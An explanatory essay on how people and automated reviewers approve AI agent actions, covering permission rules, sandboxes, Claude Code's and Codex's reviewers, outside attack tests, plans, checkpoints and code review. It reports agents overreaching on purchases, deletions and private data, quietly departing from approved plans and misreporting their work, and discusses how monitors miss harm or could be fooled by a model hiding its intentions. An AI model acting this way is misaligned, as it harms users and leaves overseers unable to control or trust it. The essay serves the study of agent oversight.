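In August 2026, Ting Yan tested users' rules against two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each of the 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in software, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's task required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and announce the trip publicly.

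The first group decided on every action. For the second group, a model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. People in the third group first chose whether to allow, be asked each time about, or never allow actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

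| | Per-action approval | Model screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions ran in every group.

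Participants left most decisions to a prompt, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block nothing useful, and someone who may later want help with a bank statement has a reason not to choose it.

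It is less clear why people with rules approved so much of the overreach they were asked about. Selection explains part of it, because anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But it can't explain all of it. Even if participants would have refused every overreach action that their rules decided automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. They also took slightly longer per prompt than people who decided on everything, so haste doesn't explain it either. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

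Some approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone in every group let the assistant call the airport, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action widens the gap in approvals to 61% against 32%. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said shortly before. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts that proposed a kind of overreach they themselves had said an assistant should never commit.

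The rules saved less time than the drop in prompts suggests. People spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing rules, and the total was not reliably shorter than under per-action approval. But people would write the rules only once, so a similar second day would take about 45 seconds less than under per-action approval, a saving of nearly a third.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rules group alone, which was small. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, people with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who decided on every action, so the result doesn't depend on the later recruits. But that comparison includes only 16 people with rules. No real money or data was at risk, and overreach made up 39% of the actions, surely far more than in ordinary use.

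The four categories were also very broad. A rule about messages to one roommate might have settled more decisions than a rule about all messages. Yan suggests that software propose such narrow rules after a user has approved several similar requests. The software would have to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan's prototype, which the participants didn't use, failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

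### Rules that people write to stop the prompts

Developers tend to make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had a rule that let nearly any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with prompts switched off.

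OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, while the developers had probably seen hundreds. That may be why the participants kept almost every decision and many of the developers gave up almost all of theirs. In both cases, the rules did little to separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

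A narrow rule, such as one that allows a project's usual test command, removes a frequent prompt at little risk. Some risk remains because a command can begin in an approved way and end with a harmful option. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends every shell command to auto mode's reviewer, even commands the user's rules allow. Each review adds a short wait.

### Boundaries instead of questions

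A sandbox can make some permission prompts unnecessary by limiting what commands can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, in which the operating system lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program a command starts. A user who can't tell what `python3 setup.py` will do therefore has less to worry about, since the script can't change files elsewhere or contact an unapproved server. If a command needs to go beyond these limits, the user gets a prompt.

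Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84%. With that cut, a developer who would otherwise face 200 prompts a day would face 32. At the 33.2 seconds needed to judge each one properly, the daily total would fall from an hour and 50 minutes to about 18 minutes, roughly what a person doing other work can manage. Codex also starts from a sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the boundary, although many of those would not have needed approval in Claude Code either.

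The main drawback of sandboxing is setup. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. On Linux, users may first have to install two extra packages. A sandbox that is too restrictive also brings back approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the actions Codex's sandbox stops are mundane network requests or simple scripts.

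Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent out and continued to use the virtual machine only for running the agent's code. The isolation also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

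Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. It argues that when an approval requires expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a fixed boundary that is always on. This argument is sound because people who can't understand a prompt have no real chance to refuse a harmful action.

But a sandbox doesn't prevent unwanted actions inside its boundary, so an agent can still delete every file in the working folder. An approved connection may also allow more than its owner intended. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and until the company fixed the problem, that connection could also carry a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. Even so, Willison plans to try harder to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, because the best models have proved so good at getting through firewalls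 when following instructions they treat as trustworthy.

### How automated reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first. Deny rules still block actions and ask rules still produce a prompt, so someone who wants to approve every code upload can do so. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules but follows narrow ones. It also lets the agent read, search and edit files in the project folder without review, on the reasoning that people can check and undo edits through version control, the system that records changes to code. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer, which can take the user's request into account.

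The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

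The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the first step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second step reduced this to 0.4% but also raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

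The reviewer works from written rules. A few apply no matter what the user says, such as the rule against sending secrets to outsiders. The user can override others by asking for the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a shared branch's history, but a direct instruction to overwrite it does. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

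Codex works differently, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The agent can do anything the sandbox permits, and a second Codex agent, whose sole job is review, judges only the requests that would otherwise wait for a person. The reviewer can look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing, but it rarely looks anything up.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project and commands under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
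| What the reviewer gets | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus output from earlier actions and the agent's visible comments |
| What happens after a refusal | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
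| How the user can overrule it | Mark a refused action for another try | Approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The companies disagree about how much information the reviewer should get. Anthropic found that giving its reviewer the agent's comments and command output made it worse at catching overreach. OpenAI gives its reviewer both but withholds the agent's hidden reasoning. No published test compares the two choices with everything else held equal.

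### What the companies' figures show

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the edge of the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would therefore have faced three questions instead of 720, which is why OpenAI says people have to step in about 200 times less often. Baumann and colleagues found 111 tool calls per session, and at that rate a person would face about one question every 30 sessions.

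A 99% approval rate is no better a measure of a model's judgement than a 97% rate is of a person's. OpenAI also tested Auto-review on artificial cases with known right answers. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker, across three kinds of action. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious. These rates are similar to the 89% that auto mode caught in the experiment where human testers caught 13.6%.

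Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic examined.

But Anthropic doesn't say how often its safety systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. Then 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. If they flagged both kinds equally often, serious harm would be 2.6 times as common in manual sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so even a comparison of all sessions wouldn't show what harm the reviewer had prevented.

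### Tests by outsiders

Both companies have a commercial interest in letting agents run for longer. Anthropic says it also paid outsiders to look for failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode and advised on improvements. When Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

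Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether outsiders could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's design. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with neither sandbox nor reviewer and 5.83% with both. OpenAI has since released a new version.

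Research groups with no tie to either company have found weaker results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits weren't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. One reason is that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer and can often achieve the same thing as a command. The reviewer also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it judged, blocking 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones.

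The researchers say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. They tested an early version and didn't test human reviewers, who might have done just as badly. Still, the result suggests that an action should reach a person when it depends on something the user never specified. For example, if a user never said whether "old branches" included the shared ones, no reviewer can find the answer in the conversation, so the agent has to ask the user.

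*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with five other existing safeguards on 682 coding tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm. The agent did harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, the lowest rate of the six, but this was only a quarter lower than the 19.7% with no safeguard. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode (44.0%) than with no safeguard (57.4%). Anthropic's own product may perform differently, because the researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent. The runs without a safeguard also used different surrounding software.

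Wu and colleagues blame the misses on what the reviewer reads. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but each project defines what "clean" deletes, and in one project that might include the source code. A model that reads only the command can't tell what it will delete, just as a person can't tell from `python3 setup.py` what the script will do.

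Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When the researchers replaced auto mode's built-in reviewer with Caper, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 further tasks that hid the damage inside a tool, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless versions. Outside Claude Code, the check took a median of 3.2 seconds.

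Caper's designers ran these tests and built the second set of tasks themselves, so their results need independent confirmation too. The method also works only for effects that someone can undo. Caper cuts off the network while it tries a command because no one can take back a message once it has left the computer.

### Errors that nobody sees

When an automated reviewer wrongly approves an action, the user usually has no reason to look at it. Claude Code lists recent refusals, which helps people find harmless actions that the reviewer blocked, but not harmful ones that it allowed. Codex saves transcripts of its reviews, so an organisation could audit a sample of approvals if it set aside the time. Sandboxed actions receive even less scrutiny. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would occur inside its workspace, where Auto-review doesn't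 check actions.

Neither company claims to have solved this. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. If the reviewer fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

Per-action approval has unseen errors as well. Someone who approves a dangerous command by reflex may not know what they allowed, even though it was on their screen. If the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment held in real use, a person would miss between eight and nine of every ten harmful commands, and auto mode would miss about one. The stronger reason for concern about automated review is that one company's model reviews actions for a great many users, so the same blind spot affects every user in the same situation.

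### Can users inspect the reviewer?

In the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested, users often had to choose between constant prompts and relying on a model they could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot could approve actions by itself even under "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking a tool entirely. Codex had a clear switch for its reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

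Academic proposals don't yet offer a complete alternative. Michael and Roesner examined 21 of them. Twelve reduced the effort of setting permissions, 11 defined permissions in precise formal terms, and 12 enforced them predictably instead of relying on a model's judgement. None did all three, and only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows, and companies can adapt part of it. Claude Code users can print its reviewer's rules, add new ones in ordinary English and have a model criticise them. But users can't tell from the rules how a model will apply them to a particular command. Editing the rules is also risky, because a user who replaces one of Claude Code's lists and leaves out the entry `$defaults` discards every built-in rule on that list.

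Automated reviewers also need setup. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the online repositories connected to it. Anthropic advises companies to list their other repositories, storage and internal services, because the reviewer will otherwise keep blocking routine work. Most people will probably never change these settings, which matters more now that the reviewer is reaching people who don't write code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

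### When the reviewer objects

An obvious compromise is to let a model flag suspicious actions and a person make the final decision. Yan's second group worked this way, and the weak point was the people. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants approved 46.1% of them. If every flag had been a refusal, no overreach would have run. The assistant would also have lost three of its 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. (The model could only allow an action or pass it on, so it might have flagged less if its flags had been final.)

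Auto mode and Auto-review both send a refusal to the agent before involving the user, so a mistaken refusal does less harm when there is another way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals it received at OpenAI. Coding tasks often have several solutions, but there may be no substitute for a particular airport ride, so an agent that handles errands would probably have to ask the user more often.

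Some users keep a few decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

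Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they don't show how common such habits are. The choices make sense, because these actions are fairly rare, easy to recognise and hard to take back. But Yan's participants had also chosen to be asked before money left their accounts or messages went out, and they approved most of the overreach anyway. Nobody has measured whether people refuse more often when they ask for only a few prompts.

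## Does approving in batches help?

Batched approval saves attention by covering several actions with one decision. The decision can come before the work, during it or after it.

| | What the person judges | What it saves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | Work in the wrong direction, and prompts along the way | The exact commands, and anything the agent decides later |
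| Checkpoint | What the agent has done so far | Rework, because errors have less time to spread | The chance to stop actions taken since the last check |
| Finished result | Everything that changed | All interruptions until the end | The chance to stop any action |

Approving in batches saves time partly because the person reads the background only once. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people took about 15 seconds longer per decision when the prompt added the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. Reading that material for ten separate prompts would take about two and a half minutes. Seeing the steps together can also reveal that they break a rule in combination, which may not be clear from any single prompt.

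Fewer interruptions help too, though perhaps more by reducing strain than by saving time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, a 2008 experiment by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, people who were interrupted during an email task finished it faster and just as well as those who weren't, but reported more stress, frustration and effort.

People may accept a bad item to get the rest of the batch, as many did with Android's bundled permissions. Some designs avoid this. Wang and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, a research system that groups related actions into one decision but still shows each of them. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent that controls particle accelerators. The agent writes a complete plan before acting, and operators can approve, edit or reject each step.

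### Why people reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If people objected to 3% of actions, and each plan contained 16 unrelated actions, they would object to something in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without scrutinising each action more.

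Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that lets the user only approve a plan or have the agent revise it, so a user who wants a different file name has to choose the same option as one who has spotted a security hole.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) shows how often people change harmless plans. In the study, 24 people used a spreadsheet agent for tasks such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film, once with a planning stage and once without. Ten of them (42%) changed the first plan, close to the rejection rate in Claude Code. With planning, people spent fewer turns correcting the spreadsheet afterwards (1.4 instead of 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8), and the finished spreadsheets were much the same.

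People stated few new requirements after reading the plan, an average of 0.7 per task, compared with 4.1 in reply to questions the agent had asked before writing it. For an ambiguous request such as "clean up old branches", asking the user which branches they mean may therefore be more useful than presenting a plan based on an unstated assumption.

### Can people spot a bad plan?

The best evidence is discouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The assistant's plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the others could only say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

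Among the people who couldn't edit, an average of about 13% distrusted each flawed plan, ranging from 3% to 21% depending on the task and group. They also distrusted the sound plans about 13% of the time, so their answers didn't distinguish good plans from bad ones.

Some of the flaws were hard to see. In one task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction every time. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer agent would probably not make this mistake. But users may still need to know how an agent works to spot the flaw in a sensible-looking plan.

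Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. It improved the currency plan slightly, but the assistant still completed that task correctly only 10% to 13% of the time. On average, edits slightly worsened all three of the plans that were already sound. For a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from around 92% to 78%.

Developers still find planning useful for other reasons. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) plan with agents to reduce later review and repairs, and report that vague plans lead agents to overlook constraints. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers say that a well-structured plan lets them leave agents running unattended, in one case for days. This saves a great deal of attention, but nobody is watching if the agent abandons the plan.

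### When the agent departs from the plan

An approved plan usually doesn't restrict what the agent can do. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. Each agent's standard instructions were to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the code and test the fix, but nothing enforced this plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduced the bug, and in some runs the agent went straight from reading the code to changing it and never tested the result. On a harder set of bugs, the agents' compliance scores were 13% lower on average. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

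These were general instructions rather than plans a user had approved, and the four models were not the strongest available. But users report the same problem with approved plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit, and 763 of them (11.5%) were about agents departing from an expected or agreed course. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." People post about unusual and annoying experiences, so the figure doesn't show how often agents depart from plans.

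An agent should sometimes depart from the approved plan, for example when it finds the bug in a different file from the one it expected. But the user approved only the original plan and may not hear about the change.

Software could catch some departures from the plan by comparing the agent's actions with it. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), plans in open-source projects most often list the steps, the files involved and the tests to run. If a plan names four files and the agent tries to edit a fifth, the software could ask the user about that edit alone. The file list wouldn't help with an opaque command such as `python3 setup.py`, so an automated reviewer would have to judge whether it fits the plan.

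### Where to put the checkpoints

Checkpoints let a person see what the agent has done before it goes further. Frequent checks take time, but with too few, the agent may build a lot of work on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model for finding the best balance.

They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Most followed the same cycle, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. For example, someone would check the result and see that the agent had booked a hotel for the wrong dates, go back through the steps to find the first mistake, tell the agent what to change, and wait while it repeated everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

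The model adds up the expected time for this cycle. If the person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step, and the sum covers every step between *i* and *j* where the first error could occur. For each possible error, the sum includes the time to find it, correct it and redo the later steps, plus the time to finish the task from there.

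The researchers' example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. The chance that all five are right is only about 32%, so a single check at the end leads to rework about two times in three. For simplicity, each check takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing a step. The example leaves out correction time because someone has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

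Dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by saving the answers to smaller ones, finds the best schedule by working backwards:

1. Before step 5, the only option is to check after step 5. The expected time is 1.5 units.
2. Before step 4, checking after both remaining steps would take 3.1 units and checking only after step 5 would take 2.4, so the algorithm saves the second option.
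3. It does the same for steps 3, 2 and 1, each time using the saved answers for the later steps.

The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps are both correct only 49% of the time, so they are worth checking before the agent builds on them. The last three steps are all correct 65% of the time, and one check is enough for them.

| When the person checks | Expected time for checks and rework |
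|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 units |

Working backwards saves more computation on longer tasks. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the algorithm evaluates only 136 pairs of starting and checking points.

### What checkpoints saved in practice

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265 (13.54% less), and 81% of participants preferred having the checks. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to consider.

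Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The saving would probably be smaller with a good agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the schedules assumed the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, an agent that got 99% of steps right needed only one check, at the end. Participants also waited for the agent, so they could respond at once. Someone doing other work might easily take more than 36 seconds to notice a checkpoint, which would cancel the average saving.

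More importantly, the model minimises the user's time, not harm. Zhou and colleagues assume that a person who checks will always recognise an error and that the agent can then redo the faulty steps. Neither assumption is safe for an action that can't be undone, such as sending confidential files to a stranger. Entering a very long redo time for that step wouldn't fix the model, because its checks come after the actions they cover, and an irreversible action needs a check beforehand. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

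### Reviewing finished work

Some teams now leave nearly all human review until the end. Anthropic describes agents at Nuro that run overnight and have finished changes ready for review by morning. A finished result has a big advantage over an approval prompt because it can show what the agent's commands did.

People still miss a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. With the ordinary record of the agent's steps, participants took just under four minutes per answer and judged 73% correctly. They judged 77% correctly with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

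That small gain came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. The study's averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed an error, the new display made them more confident, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

A reviewer also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. In about 10% of the complaints Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent had misreported what it did, for example by claiming to have updated a file it hadn't. The software should therefore build the summary from recorded changes instead of asking the agent to write it.

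### How much code can a person review at once?

Code review is the best-measured example of approving finished work. Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague examines before it joins the main version of the software. The bundle can range from one line to several thousand.

Older research on code review found that speed and size both matter. In 2009, Kemerer and Paulk analysed more than 600 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, but even then developers found only a little more than half of their defects. A 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems, published by a company that sells review software, found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes exceeded a few hundred lines or when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour. The researchers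 couldn't count the defects that everyone missed, so some of the large changes may have contained fewer defects per line.

A person reviewing 200 lines an hour needs three hours to review a 600-line change. An agent can write that change in minutes, so moving approval to the end doesn't remove the limit on human attention.

In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026) describes this problem at Assembled, a customer-support software company he co-founded. After its engineers adopted coding agents, changes became 2.5 times larger, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026.

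Assembled responded with an automated reviewer for low-risk changes. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, review each change separately, and a third agent applies the company's policy, which excludes risky areas such as billing and permissions. Within three weeks of the full launch, the system was approving 43% of the changes the company merged. Merged changes rose to 2.4 times their level before agents.

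The number of large changes merged rose 3.5-fold, even though people still had to approve most of them. Wang attributes this to reviewers being able to concentrate once the small changes were gone. But if people approved the other 57% of merged changes, they were still approving about 1.4 times as many as before agents, and these were generally the larger ones. Reviewers may have concentrated better, spent more time on reviews or read less carefully. Reported bugs fell by 27%, which is encouraging, but Wang says the period was too short to be conclusive.

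### Do people review AI-written code carefully?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests with no review fell from over 50% at the start of its data to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. However, some of the reviewers may not be people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of examining the code.

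When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take slightly more effort than reviewing human-written code. The same paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agent-written changes took longer to merge than human-written ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they merged sooner, though the difference was negligible. The second study also found large differences between agents, with Codex's changes merging fastest, perhaps because people give it simpler tasks. Merge times are a poor measure of how carefully people review, because a change can wait all weekend and then get a ten-second look.

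None of these figures measures the share of defects that reviewers catch. Measuring it would require planting known defects in real pull requests, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

### Which actions suit a batch?

Actions suit a batch if they are similar, belong to the same task and can wait. If they have already run, they should also be easy to undo. Irreversible actions can be batched too, as long as the software holds them all until the person decides. For example, a person can approve twelve emails in one decision, but must do so before any are sent, because a later review can't stop them.

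*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a compromise for medium-risk actions: the agent announces the action, and the user has about 30 seconds to cancel it. This suits someone who is at the screen, but it gives no protection overnight, when the user doesn't cancel because they are asleep.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to sort out a month of unpaid invoices. The job involves 45 corrections to the accounts, 12 reminder emails and two refunds. The agent also reads a message giving new bank details for one of the customers due a refund, and proposes to update them. If the agent asked for approval of each of these 60 actions separately, the bookkeeper would need 33 minutes to judge them at 33.2 seconds each.

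A combined design might work like this, with assumed times for the batches:

| What the bookkeeper sees | Decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that lists the accounts, the kinds of correction and who will get emails | 1 | 2 minutes |
| A digest of the 45 corrections, made in a copy of the accounts | 1 | 4 minutes |
| The 12 unsent emails, with recipients and amounts | 1 | 3 minutes |
| A separate prompt for each refund | 2 | 1 minute |
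| A prompt for the new bank details, which were not in the plan | 1 | 1 minute |
| Total | 6 | 11 minutes |

The bookkeeper has only about five seconds for each correction in the digest, so they could easily miss a wrong one. This is tolerable because the original accounts are intact and a later check can restore the right figure. The software can also put corrections that don't match a bank payment at the top. If the bookkeeper rejects one correction, the other 44 should still go through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that reviewers have the authority to roll back staged actions.

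The change to the bank details needs the most attention because it determines where a refund goes, and a fraudster could have sent the message. It is easy to undo, so a system that sorted changes only by reversibility might put it in the digest with the other corrections. The prompt should appear before the refund, show where the new details came from and suggest phoning the customer on a number the company already has.

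## What is human approval good for if it catches little?

A bookkeeper who has to approve new bank details may remember that the customer changed banks last month. Catch rates leave out much of the value of such knowledge, because researchers decide before an experiment which actions are harmful, while in real use that often depends on what the user wants.

### What people add

Much of the contact between users and agents is about what the user wants. Anthropic used its model to classify 500,000 occasions when Claude Code finished or paused its work and 500,000 when a person interrupted it. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and it stopped for approval or confirmation only 11% of the time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). No reviewer can make these choices or supply this information in the user's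 place, though a direct question may get them better than an approval prompt.

Supervising an agent can also teach people how it behaves. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said it helps to know what the agent almost always gets right and what it tends to get wrong. Clicking through approval prompts probably teaches less, because users seldom learn which approvals were mistakes.

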